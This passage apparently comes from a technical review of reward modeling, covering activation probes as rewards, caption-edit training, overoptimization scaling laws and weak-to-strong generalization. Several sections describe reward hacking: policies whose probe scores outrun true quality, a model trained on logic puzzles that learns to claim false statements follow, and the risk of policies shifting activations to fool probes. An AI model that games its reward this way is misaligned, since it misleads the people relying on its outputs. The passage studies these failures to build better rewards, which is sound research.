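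The advantage of probing also depends on the task. On a second dataset of general prompts, each with six criteria in a fixed format, the 8B model's written verdicts had a weighted accuracy of 0.888 and its probe 0.914. Fine-tuning the 1.7B model with LoRA to write verdicts raised their accuracy on this dataset from 0.518 to 0.902, above the 0.875 of a probe on the frozen model. On the science questions, written verdicts reached 0.708 after the same fine-tuning, and a probe on the fine-tuned model (0.828) did no better than a probe on the frozen one (0.835).

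### The rubric probe as a training reward

Xie and colleagues then used probes as rewards to train Qwen3-4B-Base. They fitted a new probe to 450 labeled answers and used 50 more for selection. They trained the model with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to each question (here four) and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. GPT-4o graded each trained policy on 100 held-out questions.

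| Reward model | Policy score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy before training) | 0.232 | 0.170–0.301 |
| 0.6B probe | 0.562 | 0.490–0.631 |
| 1.7B probe | 0.643 | 0.573–0.708 |
| 4B probe | 0.588 | 0.514–0.659 |
| 8B probe | 0.506 | 0.432–0.575 |
| 8B written verdicts | 0.594 | 0.523–0.662 |

Every reward model more than doubled the policy's score. The 1.7B probe's lead over the 8B written verdicts is much less certain, because the intervals overlap widely and reflect only the choice of test questions, not the variation between training runs. The probe's saving in compute is clearer. It cut scoring time from 24.98 hours to 2.33, although total training time fell only from 11.2 hours to 8.9.

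The written verdicts trained a competitive policy despite their low macro-F1 of 0.609. GRPO compares four answers to the same question, so a judge that is equally lenient with all of them can still rank them correctly. Macro-F1 penalizes that leniency, so it is a poor guide to how useful a judge is for this kind of training.

To explain the weak result with the 8B probe, Xie and colleagues examined saved groups of answers from the end of each run. With the 8B probe, all four answers in every group had rewards above 0.95, and the average standard deviation within a group was 0.0005, compared with 0.032 for the 1.7B probe and 0.102 for the written verdicts. The logistic function produces this saturation when scores are large. Scores of −1 and 2 become probabilities of 0.27 and 0.88, but scores of 6 and 9 become 0.9975 and 0.9999, so the same three-point difference in score makes almost no difference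 to the reward.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) note in *Honesty Is a Race* that standard GRPO divides each answer's advantage by the group's standard deviation. A saturated group, whose rewards differ only in the fourth decimal place, therefore produces updates as large as any other group's, but their direction depends on differences that the probe is unlikely to measure reliably. The evidence for saturation is also thin, with only eight groups per reward model.

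Another possible explanation, which the study doesn't test, is the size of the feature vector. The 8B model's hidden vectors have 4,096 numbers, and the head was trained on about 3,400 labels. A head with more weights than labels can usually fit every training label, after which larger scores keep reducing the logistic loss. Choosing the head by its loss on development data limits this growth but may not prevent it. If this is the cause, a stronger penalty on the weights or a reward based on the raw score would help more than a smaller encoder.

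In 100 blind comparisons, members of the research team preferred the answer from the policy trained with the 1.7B probe 72 times, preferred the untrained policy's answer 6 times, called 13 ties and were unsure about 9. They didn't compare the probe-trained policy with the policy trained on written verdicts. Outside the rubric format, the probe-trained policy's accuracy on 198 multiple-choice science questions rose from 33.5% to 38.8%.

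### Heads trained on edited captions

A linear head can also learn from comparisons that need no human labeling. Li, Fan and colleagues took captions of web images and made a worse version of each with simple string edits. Some edits swap words, such as changing a red fence to a blue one. Others attach the end of another image's caption, reorder the sentences and drop some, or substitute a different image's caption. Most edits change the content but keep the author and style the same, and the word swaps also preserve the length. Building 22,000 such pairs took 10 seconds on one processor core.

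They trained the head on frozen Qwen3-VL vision-language models and tested it on benchmarks of preference pairs about images. On VL-RewardBench, the head on the 32B model chose the preferred response in 72.4% of pairs, compared with a published 65.8% for GPT-4o. On Multimodal RewardBench, it scored 73.3% and GPT-4o scored 72.8% on the same pairs. On MMRB2, it scored 59.9% and GPT-4o scored 59.7%.

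GPT-4o is now a weak reference point, and the encoder itself is a better one. When the researchers prompted the same 32B model to judge the pairs in MMRB2, it scored 64.6%, 4.7 points above its own probe. In the rubric study, probes beat prompting, but the models were much smaller and the probes were trained on task labels. A probe trained on edited captions gets information about MMRB2's preferences only from the edits, whereas the prompted model can use all its knowledge about the request.

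### Choosing the layer and token

Li, Fan and colleagues found the best layer four layers below the top for the 2B model, six below for the 4B model and twelve below for the 8B and 32B models. The table compares the chosen layer with the last layer on two encoders. The five-category average leaves out two parts of Multimodal RewardBench, including a safety part that the heads judged largely by length.

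| Encoder and test | Last layer | Chosen layer | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, Multimodal RewardBench, five categories | 57.5 | 63.3 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, Multimodal RewardBench, all pairs | 69.6 | 72.4 | 2.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, VL-RewardBench | 65.9 | 68.0 | 2.1 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B, Multimodal RewardBench, all pairs | 62.8 | 69.2 | 6.4 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B, VL-RewardBench | 59.8 | 60.2 | 0.4 |

The researchers report a headline gain of 5.8 points from the choice of layer. They measured it on Multimodal RewardBench, the same benchmark whose five-category accuracy they used to choose the layer. On VL-RewardBench, which they did not use for selection, the gains are 2.1 and 0.4 points. An intermediate layer still looks like the better default, but the gain on new data is probably closer to two points than to six.

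In the rubric study, the choice of layer made little difference from layer 16 to layer 28, the last, with macro-F1 on held-out questions staying between 0.828 and 0.841. The two studies may differ because of their prompts. The rubric prompt ends by asking for a verdict, so the final layers compute that verdict at the token the probe uses. In the caption study, the input ends with the response itself, so the last layers predict the next word, which has little to do with whether the caption was accurate.

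The same contrast could explain why the two studies got different results on which tokens to use. When the prompt ends with an explicit question, the last token is the natural place to look for the answer, but without a question no single token sums up the response. For the rubric probe, the last token gave a macro-F1 of 0.834, compared with 0.761 for an average over tokens. For the caption head, averaging over the response beat the last token by 7.5 points in the one full training run that compared them. A quick sweep on stored features had ranked the last token first for three of the four model sizes, so such sweeps can mislead.

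### How the training pairs determine the reward

With fixed features and a fixed quadratic penalty on the weights, the Bradley–Terry loss is strictly convex and has a single minimum. The trained head therefore depends only on the features, the training pairs and a few settings, not on the starting point. Li, Fan and colleagues used an optimizer that doesn't apply exactly this penalty, so they tested 540 combinations of learning rate, weight decay and loss scale. Every head correctly ranked at least 99.5% of held-out pairs of the same type as the training pairs, and choosing among the heads changed benchmark accuracy by 0.03 points.

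If the score could be any function of the input, most of the loss would have its minimum at

$$s^*(x,y)=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p_{\text{real}}(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{edited}}(y\mid x)}+C,$$

where $x$ is the image and prompt, $y$ the caption, $\beta$ a scale factor in the loss and $C$ a constant. The score measures how much more likely a caption is under the process that wrote the real captions than under the editing process. Suppose the editing process often produces "blue fence" for an image and real captions almost never do. "Blue fence" then gets a low score. A caption that invents a dog is a worse error, but if both processes mention a dog equally rarely, the ratio is close to 1 and the invention costs almost nothing. The score is therefore a measure of resemblance to the edits, and it tracks accuracy only for the kinds of error that the edits imitate.

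A linear head can't represent every such function. For a head with weights $w$ and a penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}w^\top D w$, the minimum satisfies

$$D\,w^*=\frac{\beta}{\lambda}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(-\beta\,w^{*\top}d)\,d\big],\qquad d=h^+-h^-.$$

Here $h^+$ and $h^-$ are the feature vectors of the real and the edited caption, and $\sigma(\cdot)$ is the probability that the head still assigns to the wrong order. The head's weights are thus an average of the differences between these feature vectors, in which pairs with a higher $\sigma(\cdot)$ count more.

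Suppose color edits change one feature by one unit and counting edits change another by one unit, with $\beta=1$, $\lambda=0.1$ and $D$ the identity matrix. If 75% of the training pairs have color edits and 25% have counting edits, the weights are 1.44 for color and 0.78 for counting. Reversing the shares reverses the weights. Heads trained on these two mixes could have equal accuracy on a benchmark with an even mix of errors and still disagree whenever one response is better on color and the other on counting.

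Li, Fan and colleagues observed something similar with real data. They ranked edited captions by how much the edit lowered the image-text match score from CLIP, a model trained to pair images with their captions. Using the same 2B encoder, they trained one head on the 15,000 pairs whose edits changed CLIP's score least and another on the 15,000 whose edits changed it most. On the five categories of Multimodal RewardBench, the heads scored 59.7% and 60.3%. On VL-RewardBench's hallucination pairs, which test for claims the image doesn't support, they scored 72.0% and 78.4%. On its reasoning pairs, the first head did better, scoring 63.4% to the second's 56.8%. Each result comes from a single training run, but the gaps on VL-RewardBench are far larger than the 0.6-point difference on Multimodal RewardBench, which would normally be used to choose between the heads.

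The features matter too, since the same editing process led to opposite shortcuts in different encoders. The 2B head's scores tended to fall with response length (a correlation of −0.57), while the 8B head's scores tended to rise (0.44). On the length-sensitive safety pairs, the 2B head was right 99.8% of the time and the 8B head 18.7%.

### When a frozen layer isn't enough

With the 2B encoder and 15,000 pairs, Li, Fan and colleagues also compared edited captions with RLAIF-V, a public set of preference pairs labeled by AI models. They removed the VL-RewardBench items that overlap with RLAIF-V before computing the last column.

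| Training pairs | What the pairs trained | Own held-out pairs | Multimodal RewardBench | VL-RewardBench, no overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions with one word changed | head only | 82.0 | 67.3 | 74.7 |
| RLAIF-V | head only | 55.1 | 57.7 | 67.2 |
| RLAIF-V | head and language layers | 63.7 | 68.6 | 72.7 |

With the language layers frozen, a linear head trained on RLAIF-V was right on only 55.1% of new RLAIF-V pairs, barely above chance. This suggests that a linear head mostly couldn't extract the distinctions behind those preferences from that layer. Unfreezing the language layers raised accuracy on Multimodal RewardBench by 11 points. True captions were easy to tell from edited ones, and a head trained on that distinction with the layers frozen did about as well as full training on the curated pairs.

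These results qualify the pretraining explanation. With a frozen encoder, the head can learn one kind of judgment from a small number of pairs but fail to learn another from the same number. The comparison isn't quite even, because the edited captions are longer and gave the head about 2.5 times as many text tokens.

### Attention probes and steered activations

Probes on a frozen model's activations can also be nonlinear. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained small attention networks on the activations of Gemma-3-12B-IT to reduce false claims in its long answers. These probes learn which tokens to weight most when making a prediction.

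In their system, one probe marks the spans of text that make a factual claim, and another estimates the probability that each claim is false. If the probability passes a threshold, the policy gets the claim back in a separate context and has to maintain, retract or correct it. Two further probes predict whether a retraction or a correction resolved the error, and their output becomes the reward. The reward also includes factors for legibility and staying on topic, which the original Gemma rates in words.

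Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, supplied the labels. Prasad and colleagues trained the correction probe on 489,260 labeled attempts and the retraction probe on 138,498, after Gemini had checked millions of claims to train the detector. They argue that pretrained features make their probes sample-efficient, but they don't report how performance changes with the number of labels, and they used far more than a few. Their study is evidence that activations can support a useful reward, but it doesn't show that a small number of labels is enough.

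The finished system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model, as graded by Gemini, when it chose the best of 32 candidate interventions. Of those 58 points, 10 came from the policy making fewer errors initially, 13 from fixing or withdrawing errors, and 35 from inserting the corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. The original model with inserted corrections but no reinforcement learning had a reduction similar to the 31% that the trained policy achieved without inserted corrections.

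With 256 candidates, selecting with the reward probes also had a success rate nearly 15 percentage points higher than selecting by Gemma's own ratings from 1 to 10. Over the first 300 training steps, computing the rewards with probes cost about $3,818, while having Gemini grade the same work would have cost an estimated $344,064. These figures exclude the cost of the labels used to train the probes.

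*Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) uses far fewer labels and trains no reward head. It runs a frozen model on a small set of labeled examples and averages the activations of the model's attention heads, the units that move information between tokens. It then searches for the attention heads whose averages help most on validation examples. To score a new response, it writes those averages into the model and uses the probability of "Yes" after a prompt asking whether the response meets the standard.

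On RewardBench, with Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the frozen model, accuracy depended little on the number of examples.

| Method | Labeled examples | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Yes", unchanged model | 0 | 50.1 |
| Written choice between the two responses | 0 | 72.0 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 130 | 73.6 |
| Steered activations | 12 | 76.1 |
| Steered activations | 40 | 76.0 |
| Steered activations | 130 | 77.2 |

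The first 12 examples produced most of the gain, and the next 118 added about a point. The fair baseline is the model's written choice, at 72.0%, so the labels added about four to five points. The label budgets apply to each group of tasks separately, and the search for attention heads may have used more labels than the table includes. The result still fits the pretraining explanation unusually well, because the examples can only strengthen or redirect computations the model already performs.

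The same study built a benchmark in which the wrong response is the longer one. The unmodified 7B model's written choices were right on 1.4% of pairs, and GPT-4o's on 3.9%. Steering with 80 examples raised the 7B model's accuracy to 78.4%. But the examples were built the same way as the test pairs, so they may have only taught the model to favor the shorter response.

### When the policy's text moves away from the labels

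Reinforcement learning changes the text that a probe has to score, and freezing the encoder solves only part of this problem. It prevents the feature distortion that the analysis by Kumar and colleagues would predict for fine-tuning, but the head's weights still reflect the answers in its training set.

The rubric study suggests how far a probe's scores can drift. At the end of training, the 1.7B probe gave its policy's saved answers an average reward of 0.911, while GPT-4o gave that policy 0.643 on the test questions. For the 8B probe, the figures were 1.000 and 0.506. The saved answers and test answers are to different questions, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. One answer from the policy trained with the 8B probe contained repeated fragments of chat formatting, and GPT-4o scored it zero.

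Li, Fan and colleagues found a related failure even without training a policy. They had Qwen3-VL models write 16 captions per image and used the heads to pick the best. The captions picked by heads trained on edited captions were no better than the model's most likely caption, even though always picking the best caption would have reduced hallucinations considerably. A head trained to prefer human captions over the policy's captions did worse still. It scored 36% on Multimodal RewardBench, which is below chance, and picked the more hallucinated captions, presumably because it had learned to recognize whether a human or the model wrote them.

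Training on the policy's own mistakes helped. Automatic checkers labeled the policy's candidates as right or wrong, producing 3,462 pairs. A head trained on these pairs cut the rate of captions that mention absent objects by 5.1 points, although its accuracy on VL-RewardBench was only 61.5%, compared with 66.9% for the 2B head trained on edited captions. The same checker labeled the captions and measured the improvement, so the result shows that captions mention fewer absent objects, not that they are more accurate in general. It still suggests that a few thousand labels on the policy's current output can be more useful than a larger set from elsewhere.

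Prasad and colleagues trained their policy against the reward probes for 360 steps of reinforcement learning. The share of errors that Gemini judged fixed was still rising at the end, so the policy had not learned to raise its reward without correcting its claims. It also made about as many claims per answer as before (63.4 against 63.6), which means it was not reducing errors by saying less. But the probes were trained on Gemini's grades, and Gemini also graded the results, so a policy that exploited errors common to both would still appear to improve.

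### When the model under the probe changes

A probe's weights are specific to the features of one network. In the systems above, a frozen copy of the original model computes the reward features, so training the policy does not change them. But the developer has to keep both the policy and the frozen copy in memory whenever the probe runs.

Prasad and colleagues tested whether the features could come from the trained policy instead of the original model. They used the reward probes, without refitting them, to choose among 32 candidates. The rates of successful corrections and retractions were essentially the same with either model's activations. This result comes from a single seed, and the policy had stayed close to its starting point, with similar scores on standard benchmarks.

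Bottman and Oblomkov report a much larger change in behavior. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles that ask whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. The model received some reward for claiming that a statement follows even when it gave no valid proof. When this reward was too high relative to the reward for a correct refutation, the model learned to make the claim on nearly every puzzle where it was false. A linear probe fitted before this training could still predict the correct answer from the model's activations.

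The model's verdicts had therefore changed, but the features that encode the truth remained, in roughly the same direction. This is encouraging for reward probes, because the probe kept working through a change that would have ruined any judge based on the model's written verdicts. However, the reward in that experiment didn't depend on the probe, so training put no pressure on those features to change.

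If the reward were computed from the activations of the model in training, reinforcement learning could favor weight changes that move the activations toward a high score without improving the text. Prasad and colleagues cite this as a common objection to training against probes, and they avoided it by using activations from a frozen copy of the original model. The policy can still write text that scores higher than it should, as the policy trained with the 8B rubric probe did.

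## How model size changes label needs and overoptimization

If pretraining lets reward models learn from a small number of labels, larger pretrained models should need fewer, because they have usually learned more about text. Several groups have trained reward models of different sizes on different numbers of labels and fitted formulas to the results.

### A formula for accuracy

In 2022, researchers who were training a helpful and harmless chatbot asked crowdworkers to choose between pairs of its replies. They trained reward models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters (weights), on these choices. For the comparisons about helpfulness, accuracy on held-out pairs was roughly

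$$\text{accuracy} \approx 0.72 + 0.007\,\log\frac{P}{10^{11}} + 0.015\,\log\frac{D}{8\cdot 10^{4}},$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training comparisons. The researchers did not state the base of the logarithm. The natural logarithm is the likelier reading, since it is the usual convention in machine learning and they used the natural exponential to turn scores into probabilities. The table gives the gains in percentage points under both readings.

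| Change | Natural logarithm | Base 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the comparisons | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Ten times the parameters | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| From 13 million to 52 billion parameters | 5.8 | 2.5 |

The tradeoff between model size and labels does not depend on the base of the logarithm. A model with ten times the parameters reaches a given accuracy with about a third of the comparisons ($10^{7/15} \approx 2.9$ times fewer). Matching the gain from ten times the comparisons takes about 140 times the parameters. By this formula, collecting more labels is usually an easier way to raise accuracy than using a larger model.

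The count $D$ excludes some of the labels. Before training on crowdworkers' choices, every model went through preference-model pretraining, a stage Askell and colleagues introduced, on forum votes and Wikipedia edits. The crowdworkers' choices were also noisy. When the researchers judged a sample of the pairs themselves, they agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, so no model could keep improving along this line for long.

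The formula did not hold for another dataset, which consisted of human comparisons of summaries. On that dataset, the label curves changed sharply between models with a few hundred million parameters and those with a few billion. The researchers suggested that this might be related to the 6-billion-parameter model that wrote the summaries. Wang and colleagues also found that the benefit of size depended on what the test measured.

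### Optimizing against a simulated judge

Held-out accuracy is only an indirect guide to overoptimization. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured overoptimization directly in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Tracking true quality would have taken an enormous number of human judgments, so they instead used the score of a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold reward. They used this model to label pairs of responses to written instructions, marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, all starting from pretrained GPT-3 models, on 90,000 of these comparisons and held back another 10,000.

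They then optimized a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, by best-of-n sampling or by reinforcement learning, and watched the gold reward. They measured the policy's distance from its starting point by KL divergence, which for best-of-n depends only on the number of candidates:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

Picking the best of 1,000 candidates gives a KL divergence of 5.9, and picking the best of 60,000 gives 10.0. With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the gold reward followed

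$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ take different values for the two methods. The gold reward rises, peaks and falls, while the proxy reward keeps rising.

For best-of-n, the peak lies at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and has height $\alpha^2/4\beta$. With the invented values $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$, the gold reward peaks at 1.25, at a KL divergence of 6.25, which corresponds to about 1,400 candidates. Halving $\beta$ doubles the peak to 2.5 and moves it to a KL divergence of 25, which would take about 200 billion candidates to reach. A change of this size in $\beta$ can therefore determine whether overoptimization is a practical problem for best-of-n.

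Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to 1,000 candidates, and it then predicted the results at 60,000 candidates well. The formula for reinforcement learning can't hold at the start of training, because its slope at $d=0$ is infinite.

With the number of labels fixed at 90,000, larger proxies produced better policies. $\beta$ fell smoothly, and roughly logarithmically, with the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, one value of $\alpha$ fitted every size, so size affected only $\beta$. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed with size.

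Gao and colleagues link $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to different kinds of error. Suppose the proxy is the gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects partly for noise. If the noise has half the variance of the gold reward, each extra point of proxy reward brings two-thirds of a point of gold reward. This lowers $\alpha$ but can never make the gold reward fall. The gold reward falls only with a worse kind of error, such as when a proxy has learned "longer is better" from its training pairs and then scores answers longer than any of them. On this account, the smaller $\beta$ of larger proxies means that their scores are more reliable on unfamiliar text.

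One riddle from the experiments, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", illustrates the mechanism. Among 10 candidate answers, a 12-million-parameter proxy ranked a sponge highest, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Among 100, it ranked a sentence about tornadoes highest, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, it ranked an answer about potholes highest, which the gold model scored at 0.55, above the sponge. The gold reward also comes from a model, so the experiment doesn't measure the errors that the gold model shares with the proxies.

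Policy size mattered much less. The 6-billion-parameter policy started out better and gained less from optimization than the 1.2-billion-parameter policy, but their gold rewards peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

### The first two thousand comparisons

Gao and colleagues also varied the number of labels and found that with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. The average Bradley–Terry loss with 2,000 comparisons was 0.686, compared with 0.693 for guessing. The limit was the amount of data, not the number of training steps. Four passes over the same 2,000 comparisons lowered the loss only to 0.684, whereas one pass over 8,000 distinct comparisons lowered it to 0.655.

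Above the threshold, larger proxies generally improved faster, which fits the pretraining explanation. But they did not cross the threshold much earlier than small ones. This fits the explanation poorly, because if the larger models already represented answer quality, fewer labels should have been enough to find it. Gao and colleagues warn that this result contradicts other findings inside OpenAI and may be peculiar to their setup.

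There are other reasons not to treat 2,000 comparisons as a fixed requirement. At that number, the helpfulness formula predicts 64% accuracy for a 3-billion-parameter model, assuming natural logarithms and a fit that extends that far down. The models it describes had already trained on millions of forum votes. The rubric probes of Xie and colleagues did well with about 750 labels, but they made an easier kind of judgment and used a frozen encoder.

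Gao and colleagues also suspected that two proxy reward models with the same held-out loss would be equally robust to optimization, even if one reached that loss with a larger model and the other with more labels. Their data weakly supported this. If it holds, a developer can compare using a larger model with collecting more labels by held-out loss alone.

Developers can also collect labels in rounds, training a new reward model on the current policy's output each time. If the coefficients stay constant and the distances add up, splitting a total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds raises the final gold reward under reinforcement learning by $\beta d \log k$. Since $\beta$ is smaller for larger reward models, the formula implies that each extra round adds less gold reward for them at the same total distance. Gao and colleagues derived this formula but did not test it.

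### The square-root-log law

The coefficients changed less cleanly with the number of labels than with model size, and Gao and colleagues offered no formula for them. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They start from a simplified world in which every possible response has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A prompt makes each response a suitable answer with probability $p$. The developer has $M$ comparisons between responses and may move the policy by a KL divergence of at most $K$ from a starting policy that knows nothing about the rewards. However the developer uses the comparisons, the expected gain in gold reward obeys

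$$\Delta \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The proof sets two separate limits, one of which depends on KL divergence. Under the starting policy, the chosen response's reward is an ordinary draw, with mean zero once the average is subtracted. By a standard inequality, a policy within KL divergence $K$ of the starting policy can raise that mean by at most $K/t + t\sigma^2/2$ for any positive $t$. This bound is smallest at $t=\sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

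The number of labeled responses limits how much the policy can improve. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and on average at most $2pM$ of those suit a new prompt. The data give no information about other responses, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of these. The highest of $N$ normal draws is only about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the mean.

Aouad and colleagues show that the limit is nearly attainable. They compare every pair among about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses once, which reveals the full order. For a new prompt, the policy randomly draws at most $e^K$ suitable responses and picks the highest ranked. Its KL divergence is at most $K$, and it comes within a factor of about $\sqrt 2$ of the upper limit when $K$ and the number of comparisons are large. With noisy labels, the policy ranks responses by the share of comparisons they won, and a similar guarantee holds.

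With $p=0.01$, the label limit is $2.5\sigma$ for 1,000 comparisons, $3.3\sigma$ for 10,000 and $3.9\sigma$ for 100,000. The law also suggests optimizing until the KL divergence $K$ is about $\log(pM)$. Ten times as many comparisons therefore justify raising $K by only 2.3, or using about ten times as many candidates in best-of-n.

The law describes the most that can be achieved with a given number of labels, but it does not explain why the gold reward falls. The proxy in the proof is the expected gold reward given the comparisons, and optimizing such a proxy harder never lowers the gold reward on average. The decline that Gao and colleagues measured comes from proxies that differ from this expectation.

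### Testing the law on Qwen3 proxies

Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters to supply the gold reward. They took 1,000 prompts from a public chatbot site, sampled 600 responses to each and formed 300 pairs per prompt, for up to 300,000 comparisons. They trained all the weights of Qwen3 base models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. On 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, they found the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached at any $n$. They fitted $a+b\sqrt{\log M}$ to ten such peaks.

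The fit explained between 94.7% and 99.2% of the variance ($R^2$) across ten combinations of proxy size, label noise and optimization method. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, $R^2$ was 0.992, compared with 0.803 for a fit that assumed growth with $\sqrt M$ and 0.571 for one that assumed growth in proportion to $M$. The fit was only slightly worse with randomly drawn labels, a third of which differed from the noiseless ones.

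The evidence for the square root is weaker than the evidence for the logarithm. Plain $\log M$ reached 0.990 in the case just described, and with noisy labels it fitted the smallest proxy slightly better than the square-root form (0.954 against 0.951). The statistical tests favored the square root for the two larger proxies with noiseless labels. But over the range of the experiment, $\sqrt{\log M}$ rises only from 2.5 to 3.6 and is nearly linear in $\log M$, so two curves with free intercepts are hard to tell apart. Both forms imply steeply diminishing returns to labels.

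Increasing $M$ also increased the number of prompts and training steps. Every prompt contributed 300 pairs, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. A developer who collects three comparisons on each of 1,000 prompts may do much better than the curve suggests for 3,000 comparisons. Each training step used 600 comparisons and every model made a single pass through its data, so the smallest run had one step. Gao and colleagues had ruled out a shortage of steps by repeating the data, but this experiment did not include that control.

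The appendix plots the fitted line for each of the ten settings but doesn't list the intercepts and slopes. The published results therefore support one shape of curve for proxies from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, but they don't give the number of comparisons that the largest proxy saves.

### Where an encoder could enter the law

The theory contains no encoder and treats rewards as independent, so a label on one response carries no information about another. Taken literally, it allows no gain on responses that were not part of any comparison. In the experiment, however, the proxies picked out better responses even though every test prompt was new and the responses were fresh samples. That gain came from generalization between responses, which $p$ would naturally represent in the formula. Aouad and colleagues call $p$ a stylized measure of how well preference data generalize across prompts,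 but they neither estimate it nor link it to pretraining.

Better pretrained features may raise $p$, though this interpretation goes beyond their paper. Good features let one label cover many wordings of an answer, as Razin and colleagues showed with explicit reward models, so each comparison would provide information about more of the responses that suit a new prompt. In the upper limit, $p$ and $M$ appear only as a product, so an encoder that doubled $p$ would have the same effect as doubling the number of comparisons, at any label count. The interpretation could be wrong, for example if better features change the shape of the curve as well as shifting it. One could test it by fitting the curve separately for encoders with different pretraining and checking whether a single multiplier on $M$ makes the curves coincide.

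### Size and pretraining rise together

In each study behind the formulas above, the larger reward model was also better pretrained, since larger models in a family predict text better. A gain from size can therefore come from better features from pretraining or from capacity, the extra weights that help the network fit the labels during fine-tuning. Larger models also have longer feature vectors, which by itself should make a linear head need more labels. Small reward models may also rely more on crude cues such as response length.

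Some existing results tend to favor features as the explanation. The probes of Xie and colleagues became more accurate as the frozen encoder grew from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, even though the labels trained only a linear head. This comparison is imperfect because the head grew with the encoder, and the 8-billion-parameter probe worked less well as a training reward than the 1.7-billion-parameter one.

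A cleaner design would hold the architecture fixed and vary only the pretraining, by starting reward models from checkpoints saved at different points of the same pretraining run. If the later checkpoints need fewer comparisons, capacity can't be the reason. A second design would compare the label curves of a small model pretrained for a long time and a large one stopped early, chosen so that both predict text equally well. Any remaining gap would suggest that capacity matters. With frozen encoders, researchers could also compress all feature vectors to the same length before fitting the head.

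### Weak labels for a strong student

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested the pretraining explanation in an unusual way, by training a strong pretrained model on flawed labels. They trained a small model from the GPT-4 family on true labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a larger model on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on true labels, which gave a ceiling. They scored the result by the performance gap recovered,

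$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}.$$

A supervisor at 64%, a ceiling at 74% and a student at 65% would give a PGR of 10%.

On standard language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On the comparisons that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models, students usually recovered about 10% and almost never more than 20%, even when the supervisor was not much smaller. The students still beat their supervisors on these comparisons, but their pretraining made up for little of what the weak labels lacked.

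Part of the problem was that the student learned to copy the supervisor's mistakes. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy on true labels rose at first and then fell during the first pass through the data. Stopping training at the peak would have raised PGR by about five points, but finding the peak requires true labels.

Burns and colleagues got a larger gain by training the student to predict the text of the comparison data before using the weak labels. This text included the responses that people had rejected, and the training did not use information about which ones those were. PGR rose by roughly 10 to 20 points, even against a ceiling model that had the same extra training. The student's size did not change, so the gain came from what it had learned about such text, which bears directly on the confound. Some of the gain may be leakage, since people or stronger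 models wrote some of the responses. When training also stopped at the ideal point, PGR reached 30% to 40%.

On a subset of the language tasks, linear probes on frozen features averaged 72% accuracy with true labels, and full fine-tuning with true labels averaged 82%. When Burns and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on weak labels and then fitted a probe with true ones, accuracy was 78%. Fine-tuning on weak labels had made the true distinction easier to recover with a linear head, which suggests training the encoder on many cheap labels and the head on a few good ones. They didn't report this test for reward modeling.

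*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) gives a theory for regression in which the student's true error is lower than the supervisor's by at least the student's misfit, meaning its error on the weak labels. If the true score is a linear function of the strong model's features, a least-squares fit to the weak labels discards whatever part of them the features can't express, and that part is pure error. With a supervisor's squared error of 0.30 and a misfit of 0.10, the student's error is 0.20. If the features can express all of the supervisor's mistakes, the misfit is zero and the student reproduces them all. This is a plausible but untested explanation for the poor results on reward modeling, since any strong encoder can reproduce a mistake such as a preference for long answers.

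### Later results on open models

*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with open models and six public preference datasets. It trained students on the supervisors' probabilities, so a student could learn when its supervisor's preference was weak. The reward-modeling setup in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) uses the weak model's scores only to label which response is better, so a 51% preference gets the same label as a 99% one.

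The table shows how many percentage points more accurate a larger model was than a smaller one when both trained on true labels. These differences follow from the gains and PGR values that Le and colleagues report.

| Training data | Llama, 8B over 1B | Qwen3, 8B over 1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 5.3 | 3.5 |
| Anthropic Helpful | 3.2 | 0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| Anthropic Harmless | 2.5 | 0.9 |
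| PKU-SafeRLHF | 3.4 | 0.1 |
| RAIL | 1.9 | 2.7 |

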